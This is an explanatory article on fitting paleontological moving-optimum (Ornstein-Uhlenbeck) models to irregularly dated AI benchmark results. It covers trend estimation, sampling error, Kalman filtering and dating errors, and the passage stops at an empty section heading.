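# Measuring the pace of AI progress from irregularly dated benchmark results with moving-optimum models from paleontology

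## What do fossil series and AI benchmark series have in common?

Moving-optimum models are statistical models from evolutionary biology that describe how a feature of a species, such as body size, keeps adapting toward a best value that itself shifts. Paleontologists fit them to fossils from successive layers of sediment to estimate how fast the feature changed and how much of the apparent change is only noise. People who track artificial intelligence (AI) similarly want to estimate how fast the best AI systems are improving, using test scores that arrive whenever a company releases something new. Using moving-optimum models for this is a proposal. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a fit of one to the scores of leading AI models, so it is not yet known whether this works.

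### Trait series and frontier series

A trait series is a set of measurements of one feature of one fossil lineage, an unbroken line of ancestors and descendants, at successive dates. For example, in 1975 Kellogg tracked the size of the radiolarian *Eucyrtidium calvertense*, a single-celled plankton with a glassy skeleton, through the sediment. Voje (2023) reanalysed that series in *Fitting and evaluating univariate and multivariate models of within-lineage evolution*. The series has 49 samples covering 3.67 million years, or one every 76,000 years on average, with a median of 25 specimens per sample.

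Hunt's software package paleoTS, which made such analyses routine, takes four numbers for each sample, namely the mean of the trait, the variance among the specimens, the number of specimens and the age. The mean is the measurement, and the variance and number of specimens determine its sampling error, which is the gap between the measured mean and the true one that comes from measuring only a few individuals. The variance of that error is the variance among specimens divided by their number. If skeletons differ from one another with a standard deviation of 10 micrometres, the mean of 25 skeletons has a standard error of 2 micrometres, and reducing that to 1 would take 100 skeletons.

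The AI counterpart is a frontier series, which tracks the capability of the best AI model available at each date. The frontier moves only at a record release, when a new model scores higher than every earlier one. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses models' scores on many benchmarks (standardised tests for AI) to place them on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its data of 1 September 2026 include 13 record releases since the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The series runs from OpenAI's o1-mini (136.6 points, 12 September 2024) to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (162.5 points, 9 June 2026), with gaps of 16 to 104 days between releases. All but one of the scores come with a 90% interval, between about 3 and 6.5 points wide, while the median step from one record to the next is 2.2 points.

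METR, another research organisation, measures the frontier by time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR added points to its chart from March 2025 onwards, the last being Claude Mythos in May 2026. Analysts in both fields often take logarithms first, so that every doubling counts as the same distance. Voje gives the radiolarian's size in log micrometres, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* uses the natural logarithm of the time horizon.

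Fossil series and AI benchmark series both measure the thing of interest indirectly. Researchers might use 25 specimens to estimate the mean of a whole population that lived two million years ago, or a few hundred test questions to estimate what an AI model can do. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) writes a benchmark score as a hidden capability measured by an instrument, plus an error. The instrument includes the benchmark version, prompting method, computing budget for the answer and scoring method. Costa uses the equation to set out what a forecast has to assume and does not fit it to data. The fossil version is simpler because a measured mean is the true mean plus sampling error.

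Calculating a rate of progress directly from such data is unreliable. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came out on 31 March 2025 with a score of 144.6, and OpenAI's o3 followed sixteen days later with 147.1, a rate of 55 ECI points a year. The same calculation gives less than 2 points a year from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5 Pro in October. The straight line that Epoch AI fits to all 13 releases rises by 14 points a year. Progress may have sped up and slowed down this much, but the intervals of Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 overlap, and a score that was somewhat too low followed by one somewhat too high would look the same.

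### Three models of change

To tell real change from noise, we have to assume something about how the hidden quantity can move between readings. Paleontologists use three standard models of this movement: the random walk, the random walk with a trend, and stasis. A made-up score that starts at 100 shows how they differ.

In a random walk, changes over separate intervals are independent of each other and average zero. For example, yearly changes of +2, −1, −3 and +1 would take a score from 100 to 102, 101, 98 and then 99. At the start, the best guess for any later date is 100, but the variance around that guess grows in proportion to the time elapsed. The variance added per unit of time is called the step variance. With a step variance of 4 per year, the standard deviation is 2 after one year and 4 after four years (a variance of 16). The score has no tendency to return to 100, so if it is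 98 in year three, the best guess for year four is also 98.

A random walk with a trend has one more parameter, the trend rate (*m*), which is the average directional change per unit of time. The expected value at time *t* is the starting value plus *m* times *t*, and the trend doesn't change the spread around it. With *m* = 3 per year, the invented score should reach 103 after one year and 112 after four. A single year is weak evidence about the trend, because random change would cause about one series in fifteen to decline. Over four years, only about one in 700 would decline.

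Stasis is fluctuation around a fixed value. Each true value is drawn independently of the one before it, so the score might run 101, 98, 103, 99, and the expected difference between two values is the same whether they are one year or a million years apart. An unusually high value will probably be followed by a lower one, unlike in a random walk. In the extreme case, called strict stasis, the true value never changes, and all differences in the data come from sampling error.

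| Model (start at 100) | Expected after 1 year | Expected after 4 years | Standard deviation after 1 year | Standard deviation after 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk, step variance 4 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 4 |
| Random walk with a trend, *m* = 3, step variance 4 | 103 | 112 | 2 | 4 |
| Stasis about 100, variance 4 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 2 |

These figures describe the true score. Measured scores also include sampling error, which is a problem because it resembles stasis. Both produce independent scatter of the same size whether two readings are a week or a century apart. If each reading of the invented score has an error variance of 1, then under the random walk the difference between two readings a year apart has a variance of 6, of which 4 is real change and 2 is error (1 from each reading). For readings a month apart, real change contributes only 0.33 while error still contributes 2,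 so about six sevenths of the variance is noise. More frequent releases therefore help less than their number suggests.

The three models describe patterns of change, not their causes. Voje points out that a lineage whose history best fits a random walk need not have changed at random in each generation. The fit only means that changes accumulated in a meandering way, and natural selection may have driven all of them. Similarly, a random walk could be a fair description of AI progress even if engineers had planned every gain, as long as the size of one gain didn't help predict the size of the next. The Ornstein-Uhlenbeck models, which include the moving-optimum model, add a pull toward an optimum.

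### Likelihood and AICc

Paleontologists choose among the models by likelihood, which is how probable the observed readings are if a given model, with given parameter values, is true. (For continuous measurements it is strictly a probability density.) Software tries out values of the trend rate and the step variance until it finds those that make the observed series most probable. A richer model can always fit at least as well as a simpler one that it contains, so likelihood alone would favour complication. AICc corrects for this with a penalty:

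AICc = −2 ln *L* + 2*k* + 2*k*(*k* + 1)/(*n* − *k* − 1)

Here *L* is the model's highest likelihood, *k* is the number of its parameters and *n* is the number of readings. The model with the lowest score is preferred. A random walk has two parameters, the starting value and the step variance, and adding a trend makes three. With 13 readings, as in the frontier series, the third parameter raises the penalty from 5.2 to 8.7, so the model with a trend scores better only if it makes the data more than about 5.7 times as probable. With the 49 readings of the radiolarian series, the threshold is 3.1 times. The score only ranks the candidate models against each other, so the best of them may still fit badly.

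The choice of model can also depend on how the likelihood is computed. The default method in paleoTS analyses all readings jointly, using the means, variances and covariances that the model implies. Another method uses the differences between neighbouring readings and treats them as independent. The two methods usually agree, but they differ on a long, noisy trend. One reading that is too high makes the step before it look too large and the step after it too small, so the errors in neighbouring differences are related. In a simulated example with 40 samples in the paleoTS guide, the joint method gives clear support for the trend, while the difference method gives it barely more support than a plain random walk.

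### What researchers have fitted to AI scores so far

Most published work on the pace of AI fits a curve to scores against release date. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) used straight lines and S-curves. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the kind of scale the ECI uses, and estimated that record-setting models improved by 0.55 units a year on its own scale (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). Epoch AI now fits two lines, with slopes of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) rebuilds the index as four abilities and also extrapolates linear trends.

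Much of the dispute is about the shape of the curve. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fitted a straight line and two kinds of S-curve to the highest score so far on each benchmark, and chose among them by AIC, which is AICc without the correction for small samples. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted METR's data more closely with an S-shaped model than with METR's exponential, though the S-shaped model had more parameters. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found that four trend shapes fitted the data equally well but gave different forecasts. A linear trend reached a time horizon of one month in September 2028, and a quadratic one reached it in November 2027.

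An ordinary least-squares fit also assumes that each model's distance from the line is independent of the last one's, which amounts to stasis around a moving line. If a release lands three points above the line, the next one should fall back to it. In a random walk with a trend, those three points would be a lasting gain, and later progress would build on them. If progress follows such a walk, a slope estimated from a short series is less certain than the regression suggests. Epoch AI allows for uncertain scores by refitting its line in 500 resampled versions of the index, but the scatter it adds around each line is still independent from one date to the next.

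Other work leaves time out of the statistics. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated the time horizons of 26 AI models from results on 228 tasks, and they stress that the calculation doesn't use release dates. The steady growth on METR's chart appears when someone plots the results against release date. It is reassuring that no assumed trend has shaped the points, but this approach doesn't separate trend from noise.

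The closest AI study is *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026), which treats an AI model's accuracy as a time series and forecasts it by several methods. These include ARIMA, a standard family of time-series models, with the version chosen by AICc, and exponential smoothing, which gives the best forecast for a random walk observed with noise at regular intervals. Across 19 openly available AI models and 12 dated collections of test material, carrying forward the latest year's accuracy cut the average error by about a third compared with averaging all earlier years. But each series follows a fixed AI model across test material from different dates, so it shows how accurate that model is on newer text, not how fast the frontier moves.

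Educational testing has come closer to the fossil approach. *Dynamic Bayesian Item Response Model with Decomposition (D-BIRD)* (2025) presents a state-space model, which combines a hidden process with a separate rule for how noisy measurements arise from it. The model splits a student's ability into a trend shared by the whole cohort and a personal deviation. Both follow random walks and are estimated from right and wrong answers, but neither is pulled toward an optimum. The model also tracks the same students from one test to the next, whereas each point in a frontier series belongs to a different AI model, often from a different company.

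## How does a model of a trait tracking a moving optimum work?

The simplest Ornstein-Uhlenbeck model has a fixed optimum. It splits the change in a trait over a very short time into a pull and a random change:

dy = α(θ − y) dt + σ dW

Here *y* is the true value of the trait, θ is the optimum, d*t* is the short stretch of time and d*y* is the change in the trait during it. The pull is the distance from the optimum, θ − *y*, multiplied by the pull strength α. The random changes d*W* are normally distributed and independent from one moment to the next, with mean zero and a variance of one per unit of time. Multiplying them by σ gives the trait a step variance of σ². If α is zero, only the random walk remains.

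Suppose that the invented score of 100 now has an optimum of 110 and a pull strength of 0.69 per year. The pull first raises the score at 6.9 points a year, but at 105 it is only half as strong. The expected value after time *t* is

E[y(t)] = e^(−αt) y₀ + (1 − e^(−αt)) θ

This is a weighted average of the starting value *y*₀ and the optimum. The weight on the starting value halves every ln(2)/α units of time, which is the half-life. In the example the half-life is one year, so the expected score is 105 after one year, 107.5 after two and 108.75 after three. The half-life would be the same if the optimum were 200. Some authors prefer 1/α, which is about 1.44 half-lives. *Phenotypic evolution studied by layered stochastic differential equations* (Reitan, Schweder and Henderiks, 2012) calls it the characteristic time, because the correlation between two values that far apart in time has fallen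 to 1/e, or about 37%.

The pull also makes the effects of past random changes fade over time. The variance around the expected value is σ²/(2α) × (1 − e^(−2αt)), which levels off at σ²/(2α), the stationary variance. With a step variance of 4 per year, the standard deviation of the score never exceeds 1.7 points, whereas in a random walk it would keep growing.

### From natural selection to moving peaks

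*Natural Selection and Random Genetic Drift in Phenotypic Evolution* (Lande, 1976) introduced the model to evolutionary biology. Lande assumed that fitness follows a bell curve of width *w* that peaks at the optimum. Selection then moves the population mean a fixed fraction, *h*²*P*/(*w*² + *P*), of its distance to the optimum in each generation. Here *P* is the trait's variance among individuals, and *h*² is the heritability, which measures how much of a selected difference passes to the offspring. Because only *N* individuals become parents, chance adds a variance of *h*²*P*/*N* to the mean per generation. A linear pull plus normally distributed random changes makes an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, which Uhlenbeck and Ornstein had studied in 1930 as a model of Brownian motion.

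In Lande's worked example, *w* is ten times the standard deviation among individuals, the heritability is 0.2 and *N* is 50. The pull strength is then about 0.002 per generation, so the half-life is 350 generations. Even at one generation a year, the average gap of 76,000 years between samples in the radiolarian series would contain more than 200 half-lives. A population that started far from a fixed optimum would have reached it long before the next sample.

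Thomas Hansen therefore reinterpreted the equation in 1997 as describing how a population's current fitness peak moves, while the population stays close to that peak. The optimum in the equation is then a "primary optimum", the average peak that many species would reach after evolving for a long time in the same niche. Hansen's first example compared the tooth height of grazing and browsing horses, according to *A Cautionary Note on “A Cautionary Note…”* (Grabowski, Pienaar and colleagues, 2023), a defence of such models. On this reading, a half-life of a million years is the time the peak takes to move halfway to the primary optimum, and it doesn't imply that selection is weak. Not everyone accepts that Lande's version is too fast for long time scales. Estes and Arnold argued in 2007 that models with stabilizing selection can explain divergence on all time scales.

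Two 2008 papers extended this work. Hunt, Bell and Travis fitted the fixed-optimum model to a fossil series from a stickleback fish lineage adapting to a new optimum. Hansen, Pienaar and Orzack (2008), in *A Comparative Method for Studying Adaptation to a Randomly Evolving Environment*, let the optimum move. They worked with living species on an evolutionary tree and made the optimum depend on another variable that follows a random walk. Voje adapted their model to single fossil lineages in 2023 and published it in the R package evoTS, which takes the same data as paleoTS.

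### What changes when the optimum moves

The moving-optimum model adds a second equation:

dθ = σ_θ dW_θ

The optimum now follows a random walk with step variance σ_θ², and its random changes are independent of the trait's own. The trait influences nothing in return. Its expected value is the same as before, with the starting optimum θ₀ in place of θ. Its variance is, in Voje's form,

Var[y(t)] = (σ² + σ_θ²)/(2α) × (1 − e^(−2αt)) + σ_θ² t [1 − 2(1 − e^(−αt))/(αt)] + ε

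where ε is the variance of the sampling error. The first term levels off, while the second eventually grows in proportion to time. They don't correspond to two separate sources of variation, however, and the second is even negative at first. Sorting the same terms by source makes them easier to read:

Var[y(t)] = σ²/(2α) × (1 − e^(−2αt)) + σ_θ² [t − 2(1 − e^(−αt))/α + (1 − e^(−2αt))/(2α)] + ε

The first part now comes from the trait's own random changes and is the same as with a fixed optimum. The second part comes from the movement of the optimum, which reaches the trait late. A shift in the optimum that happened *v* years ago has by now moved the trait by a share of 1 − e^(−αv), or half of the shift after one half-life. In the example with a half-life of one year, giving the optimum a step variance of 4 per year as well leads to these variances, without sampling error:

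| Years since start | Variance of the optimum | Trait variance from its own changes | Trait variance from the optimum's movement | Total trait variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.9 | 8.1 | 10.9 |
| 16 | 64 | 2.9 | 55.3 | 58.2 |

The trait's own changes dominate over short periods and the optimum's movement over long ones, so a series has to be several half-lives long to contain much information about how the optimum moves.

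The likelihood also needs the covariance between readings, which expresses how far they rise and fall together. For an earlier reading at time *s* and another one *u* years later, it is

Cov[y(s), y(s+u)] = (σ² + σ_θ²)/(2α) × (1 − e^(−2αs)) e^(−αu) + σ_θ² s [1 − (1 + e^(−αu))(1 − e^(−αs))/(αs)]

The first term fades as the readings get further apart. The second doesn't fade to zero, because any movement of the optimum that the trait had absorbed by the earlier date is still there at the later one. In the example, readings at years 4 and 16 have a covariance of 10.6, or a correlation of 0.42. With a fixed optimum their covariance would be less than 0.001. This lasting correlation is how a moving optimum shows up in data. Sampling error is missing from the formula because the errors of different readings are independent. (The online guide to evoTS prints the last denominator with the time of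 a different sample. The version in Voje's paper, given here, agrees with the equations of Hansen and colleagues.)

The expected values, variances and covariances define a multivariate normal distribution for the whole series, and they can be calculated for any set of dates, evenly spaced or not.

By default, *evoTS* assumes that the trait starts at its optimum, which can greatly affect the estimated half-life. Voje's guide to *evoTS* fits the model to the diameter of a diatom, a single-celled alga, using 63 samples spanning almost 14,000 years. The estimated half-life is a little over 2,000 years under the default assumption, but drops to about 800 years when the starting optimum is a separate parameter. In both fits the optimum's step variance is practically zero, so the model reduces to the fixed-optimum model, which has a better AICc score because it has one fewer parameter.

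### Very weak and very strong pull

If the half-life is much longer than the whole series, the trait hardly responds to the optimum. The terms with σ_θ² cancel, the variance becomes σ²*t*, and the trait follows a random walk with its own step variance.

This limit has no sharp boundary. Grabowski and colleagues simulated random walks, which have no pull, on evolutionary trees and fitted a fixed-optimum model to them. On one set of trees with 25 species, the median estimated half-life was 1.66 times the height of the tree (the time from its root to the present). The estimates ranged from 0.13 tree heights to infinity, and a significance test wrongly rejected the random walk in 12% of runs. Grabowski and colleagues don't think this discredits the model. They point out that a pull with a very long half-life is practically a random walk, so researchers should look at the estimated half-life and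 its uncertainty as well as the test result. That helps with the long estimates, but the few very short ones could still be mistaken for a real pull.

At the other extreme, the half-life is much shorter than the gaps between readings, so the trait catches up with every shift in the optimum before the next reading. The trait's own random changes still scatter it around the optimum, with stationary variance σ²/(2α). If this variance is negligible, the trait equals the optimum and follows a random walk with step variance σ_θ². Otherwise, each reading is the optimum plus an independent deviation. Economists call this random walk plus independent noise the local level model.

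Both extremes can therefore produce a plain random walk. The step variance describes the trait's own random changes if the pull is weak, and the optimum's if the pull is strong. Voje considers a strong pull more likely for many fossil traits that matter to survival, because such traits rarely change by chance alone for long. The data can't show which case holds, because the two processes have the same distribution.

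The independent deviations in the local level model also look exactly like sampling error. Paleontologists can separate the two only because they calculate the sampling error beforehand. If they underestimate it, they will overestimate how much the trait fluctuates around its optimum.

### Giving the optimum a direction

The standard moving-optimum model has no trend rate. Hansen and colleagues show in an appendix that the expected value of the optimum stays at θ₀. According to its help page, the evoTS function *opt.joint.OUBM* estimates the starting value, the two step variances, the pull strength and, if the user wants one, a separate starting optimum. The model can fit a long rise only if the optimum happens to drift upward or the trait starts far below it and catches up. Its forecast rises or falls toward the current estimate of the optimum and then stays flat. This is a serious weakness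 for a series like the AI frontier, which gained about 26 ECI points in 21 months.

A very distant optimum can produce what looks like a trend for a while. With a pull strength of 0.1 per year and an optimum 140 points away, the trait starts rising at 14 points a year. With half the pull and twice the distance, it starts at the same rate. After a year, the expected gain is 13.3 points in the first case and 13.7 in the second, a difference that would be hard to detect in a short, noisy series. Grabowski and colleagues note that in such cases the rate of the trend can still be estimated accurately even though the pull strength and the optimum cannot. But a fixed optimum always implies that progress will slow as the trait approaches it, and a short series may contain no evidence for that.

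The more direct solution is to add a trend rate *m* to the optimum:

dθ = m dt + σ_θ dW_θ

The expected optimum is now θ₀ + *mt*. Let *G* be the expected gap between the optimum and the trait. The optimum widens the gap by *m* per unit of time, and the pull narrows it by α*G*, so

dG/dt = m − αG

If the gap is small, the optimum moves away faster than the trait follows, and the gap grows. If it is large, the trait gains on the optimum. From any starting gap *G*₀, the solution is

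G(t) = m/α + (G₀ − m/α) e^(−αt)

so the gap settles at *m*/α. At that distance the pull moves the trait at α × *m*/α = *m*, the same rate as the optimum. After the start has worn off, the expected trait is

E[y(t)] = θ₀ + mt − m/α = θ₀ + m(t − 1/α)

which is the value that the expected optimum had 1/α earlier. The trait rises as fast as the optimum but trails it by *m*/α in value and 1/α in time.

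Suppose that the optimum rises by 14 points a year, the slope of Epoch AI's line for reasoning models, and that the pull strength is 4 per year, chosen only for illustration. The trait eventually trails the optimum by 3.5 points, a delay of three months. The half-life, which is the time a gap takes to halve when the optimum stands still, is shorter, at about 63 days. If the trait starts at its optimum, it rises slowly at first and gains 10.6 points in the first year, while the optimum gains 14.

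With these values, the frontier series would lie between a random walk, which a very weak pull would produce, and a series of independent deviations, which a very strong pull would produce. If the optimum didn't move, a deviation from the expected path would shrink to 84% of its size over the shortest gap between record releases (16 days) and to 32% over the longest (104 days).

The lag is harder to estimate than the trend rate. Once the lag has settled, the expected values form a straight line with slope *m*, whatever the pull strength α. An optimum 3.5 points ahead with α = 4 gives the same line as an optimum 0.35 points ahead with α = 40. Only the early part of the series and the scatter of readings around the line can distinguish these cases. The early part helps only if the lag had not settled when the series began, and assuming that the trait started at its optimum would partly determine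 the estimated lag in advance.

The trend doesn't change the variances or covariances. The extended model contains most of the simpler ones as special cases, if a strong pull means a short half-life with the stationary variance held constant:

| Pull | Optimum | Resulting series |
|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Any, unless very distant | Random walk |
| Strong | Fixed | Stasis |
| Strong | Random walk | Random walk plus independent noise (local level model) |
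| Strong | Straight line | Straight line plus independent noise, as in ordinary regression |
| Strong | Random walk with a trend | Random walk with a trend, plus independent noise |

### Do existing models already include such a trend?

In 2012, Reitan and colleagues developed a broader family of models for the size of fossil algae at six ocean sites. The models have up to three layers, in which the population mean tracks an optimum and the optimum can track an unmeasured environmental process. Their general equation includes an input that can change over time in a predetermined way. If this input is a constant *m* for the optimum and the optimum's own pull is zero, the result is exactly the model with a trend.

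They didn't fit that version, though. In their 710 model variants, the lowest layer is either an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process around a constant level or an approximate random walk with its characteristic time set to a billion years. They used the input only for the constant level and for a record of global temperature.

The current R package *layeranalyzer* comes closer, with an option that adds a linear time trend (Reitan 2026, manual updated in August). The option works only if the lowest layer is an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, not a random walk. The optimum then fluctuates around a line and tends to return to it, unlike in the random walk with a trend derived above. If a breakthrough lifted the optimum five points above its expected path, *layeranalyzer* would forecast that the lead will shrink, while the random walk with a trend would keep all five points in its forecast.

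## How are uneven gaps and uncertain dates handled?

Known gaps of unequal length are the easiest timing problem, because the moving-optimum model's equations are in continuous time and give an exact result for any interval. Errors in the dates are harder to handle, because the standard software treats every date as exact. A missing stretch of the record can be treated as a long gap if its length is known, but if it goes unnoticed, it also makes the dates wrong.

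### An exact step over any gap

Hunt, Martínez-Rivera and colleagues (2025), in *Using state space models to understand trait evolution in fossil lineages*, derive the step for a fixed optimum. Over a gap of length *D*,

y(t + D) = θ + e^(−αD) [y(t) − θ] + noise

so the trait keeps a fraction e^(−αD) of its distance to the optimum. The noise has the variance given earlier for this model, with *D* in place of *t*. With a pull strength of 4 per year, it reaches 30% of the stationary variance over the shortest gap between record releases (16 days) and 90% over the longest (104 days).

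A cruder method multiplies the pull at the start of the gap by the length of the gap, which leaves the trait at 1 − α*D* of its initial distance from the optimum. This works for a 16-day gap, giving 82% instead of the exact 84%. For a 104-day gap it gives −14% instead of 32%, which would put the trait on the far side of the optimum.

If the optimum moves, the hidden state has two parts, the trait and the optimum. Solving the two equations of the model over a gap *D*, with the trend rate *m* included, gives

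y(t + D) = e^(−αD) y(t) + (1 − e^(−αD)) θ(t) + m [D − (1 − e^(−αD))/α] + η_y

θ(t + D) = θ(t) + mD + η_θ

The noise terms η_y and η_θ are normally distributed with mean zero. The variance of η_y is the trait variance given earlier for the moving-optimum model, with *D* in place of *t* and without sampling error. The other variance and the covariance are

Var[η_θ] = σ_θ² D

Cov[η_y, η_θ] = σ_θ² [D − (1 − e^(−αD))/α]

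The covariance is positive because a rise in the optimum early in the gap pulls the trait up by the end of it. A trait value above the prediction is therefore evidence that the optimum has risen too, which is useful because nobody can measure the optimum directly.

### One cycle of the Kalman filter

The Kalman filter is an algorithm that processes the series one reading at a time, keeping a running estimate of the hidden state. For example, suppose the invented score from earlier starts at exactly 100 and its optimum at exactly 110, and a reading of 108 with a sampling error variance of 1 arrives a year later. As before, the half-life is one year, both step variances are 4 per year, and there is no trend.

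1. Predict: the score should cover half its distance to the optimum, so the filter predicts a score of 105 and an optimum of 110. The variances of these predictions are 2.56 and 4, and their covariance is 1.11.
2. Compare: the reading is 3 points above the predicted score.
3. Weight: the variance of this difference is 3.56, of which 2.56 comes from the prediction and 1 from sampling error. The score gets a weight of 2.56/3.56 = 0.72, and the optimum gets 1.11/3.56 = 0.31.
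4. Update: the estimated score rises by 0.72 × 3 to 107.2, and the estimated optimum by 0.31 × 3 to 110.9. Their variances fall to 0.72 and 3.65.
5. Add to the likelihood: a normal distribution with variance 3.56 has a log density of −2.82 at a distance of 3 from its mean. The filter adds this number to a running total.

If the reading were noisier, with an error variance of 9, its weight would fall to 0.22 and the estimated score would rise to 105.7.

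If the next reading comes after three months instead of a year, the filter repeats the cycle with *D* = 0.25. The score should cover 16% of its remaining distance in that time, so the new prediction is 107.8. At the end of the series, the running total is the log-likelihood of all the readings for these parameter values. The software repeats the pass with other values until it finds the highest total.

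### The same likelihood from a matrix

The joint method in paleoTS and evoTS has no such cycle. It uses the covariance matrix of the whole series, which has one row and one column per reading. Uneven gaps only change the numbers in the matrix. Hunt points out in a review published with Hopkins's *Advances in understanding how stratigraphic structure impacts inferences of phenotypic evolution* (2024) that paleontologists' model-fitting methods have accepted any spacing since 2006.

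Both methods give the same likelihood apart from a constant, and the same estimates within the precision of the search. The filter is faster for long series because it doesn't have to invert the matrix. According to Hunt and colleagues, this matters mostly above 100 samples, where the inversion becomes slow and can fail. For 13 record releases, the choice of method makes no difference.

The filter's other advantage is that it produces a prediction error for every reading. If the model is right, these errors should look like independent draws from one normal distribution once each is divided by its standard deviation. Hunt and colleagues fitted a random walk to the spine counts of a diatom and found that the errors were more spread out early in the series, so they tried models in which the step variance falls over time.

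With either method, the search can miss the best parameter values because the likelihood can have several peaks. Reitan and colleagues started their search from about 50 widely scattered points, which worked reasonably well for models with few parameters. For larger models, they got stable results only by starting from values that a Bayesian analysis had found plausible. Voje's guide to evoTS also recommends several starting points for the moving-optimum model.

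### Which estimates improve with more samples?

Hunt and colleagues simulated series of 20, 40, 80 and 160 samples, with spacings of 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1 time unit and 100 runs for each setting. They changed the number of samples, the spacing and the total span in three different combinations:

| Parameter | More samples, same span | Longer span, same spacing | Same number of samples, longer span |
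|---|---|---|---|
| Trend rate (random walk with a trend) | No improvement | Better | Better |
| Step variance (random walk with a trend) | Better | Better | No change |
| Pull strength (fixed-optimum model) | Better | Better | Worse |
| Optimum (fixed-optimum model) | No improvement | Better | Better |
| Starting value (fixed-optimum model) | No change | No change | No change |

Without sampling error, the best estimate of the trend rate is the last value minus the first, divided by the span *T*. The readings in between cancel out, so denser sampling doesn't make the estimate more precise. Random change adds a variance of σ²*T* to the numerator, which gives the trend rate a standard error of σ/√*T*. In the simulations, the true trend rate was 5 and the step variance σ² was 25. The standard error is 3.2 over a span of 2.5 time units and 1.1 over a span of 20, whether the series has 20 samples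 or 160.

Finance has the same problem. In *Unrealistic Expectations*, Das and Ostrov (2024) apply the formula to a stock's expected return and stress that sampling the returns more often doesn't make the estimate more precise. If the returns have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points a year, a century of prices still leaves a standard error of 2 points. Halving the standard error takes four times the span, which for a 21-month frontier series would be seven years of data.

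Sampling error adds uncertainty to the estimate, which extra readings near the two ends can reduce. But no number of readings can bring the standard error below σ/√*T*. In the moving-optimum model with a trend, the limit is σ_θ/√*T*, because even observing the optimum at every moment would leave that much uncertainty.

Ordinary regression assumes independent scatter around the line, so going from 20 to 160 readings in the same span would cut its reported standard error by about 65%. If the series is really a random walk with a trend, that drop does not reflect a gain in precision.

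The pull strength is different because we estimate it from the changes between neighbouring readings. If readings are many half-lives apart, each deviation from the optimum has disappeared by the next reading. We can then estimate only the stationary variance σ²/(2α), which stays the same if σ² and α both double. With closer readings, we can see how quickly deviations shrink.

This benefit soon runs out, however. For a long, evenly spaced series without sampling error, the standard error of the pull strength is approximately

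√[(e^(2αD) − 1)/(TD)]

As the gap *D* shrinks, the standard error approaches √(2α/*T*), not zero. With the true pull strength of 0.5 that Hunt and colleagues used and a span of 20 time units, reducing the spacing from 1 to 1/8 should lower the standard error from 0.29 to 0.23, and continuous observation would lower it only to 0.22. As *Statistical inference for epidemic processes in a homogeneous community* (2020) explains, continuous observation over a fixed interval identifies the step variance but not the pull.

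The formula also accounts for a simulation that seems to contradict Hunt and colleagues. *Mean Reverting Portfolios via Penalized OU-Likelihood Estimation* (2018) reduced the spacing from 0.1 to 0.01 over a span of 100 and found no improvement in the estimated pull strength, whose true value was 2. The formula predicts that this change would reduce the standard error only from 0.22 to 0.20. Lengthening the span to 500 at the original spacing did improve the estimate, and the formula predicts a standard error of 0.10 in that case. A longer span also reduces the bias of the estimate, according to *On Finite Time Span Estimators of Parameters for Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Processes* (2025).

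The "worse" in the table is harder to explain. Hunt and colleagues attribute it to widely spaced readings that look independent, but the half-life in their simulations was 1.4 time units, so a trait was still 61% as far from the optimum after the widest gap. *On the Estimation of Parameters from Time Traces* (2018) found a best spacing for a fixed number of samples, and the formula above puts it at about 1.15 half-lives. All the simulated gaps were shorter than that, so stretching the series should have improved the estimate.

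Close spacing also makes it more important to estimate the sampling error accurately. *Estimation of Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Process Using Ultra-High-Frequency Data* (2018) shows that ignoring measurement noise distorts the estimated variance and autocorrelation. Suppose the pull strength is 4 per year, readings are 16 days apart, and the noise variance equals the stationary variance. The noise then lowers the correlation between neighbouring readings from 0.84 to 0.42. An analyst who ignored the noise would infer a pull strength of about 20 per year instead of 4, and a half-life of 13 days instead of 63.

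All of these simulations had a fixed optimum or no optimum. Voje reports that the software generally recovers the moving-optimum model's parameters well, and more precisely from longer series, but with occasional outliers. Because the optimum's movement shows only over several half-lives, estimating its step variance probably depends on the total span even more than estimating the pull strength does.

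### Wrong dates

Researchers can't directly date fossils older than about 1.5 million years. They infer their ages from the surrounding rock with an age-depth model, which converts a position in the rock into a date. The simplest kind assumes that sediment built up at a constant rate, without interruption, between a few layers of known age.

A wrong age-depth model, which assigns dates to rock layers by their depth, can make gradual evolution look like a burst. Malmgren, Berggren and Lohmann found unusually fast change in fossil foraminifera, single-celled organisms with shells, over about 600,000 years, and suggested that such bursts might be common. MacLeod later revised the dates and showed that the burst coincided with a condensed layer, in which a thin band of rock represents a long time, and that the change was gradual under the new dates. Hohmann, Koelewijn and colleagues (2024) recount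 this case in *Identification of the mode of evolution in incomplete carbonate successions*.

The effect of a dating error depends on whether the samples share it. Independent errors act much like extra sampling error. For a trait that changes by 5 units per million years, a date that is off by 20,000 years shifts the expected value by 0.1 units. If the whole time scale is stretched by 10%, estimates of the trend rate, the pull strength and the step variances are all about 9% too low. Collecting more fossils from the same rock would not reveal this error.

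For a random walk with a trend, errors in the middle of the series affect the estimated trend rate less than errors at its ends, because the rate depends mainly on the total change and the total span. Errors in the middle can still distort the estimated step variance. Suppose a trait has a trend rate of 5 and a step variance of 1 per million years, and researchers spread 100 samples evenly over two million years without noticing a gap of half a million. The trait changes by about 2.5 units during the gap, but the assigned dates place that change within 20,000 years. The estimated trend rate would still be about right, but the estimated step variance would be roughly four times too high. In a model with a pull, an unnoticed gap can also make the pull look too strong, because a deviation seems to vanish almost at once.

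### Missing stretches of rock

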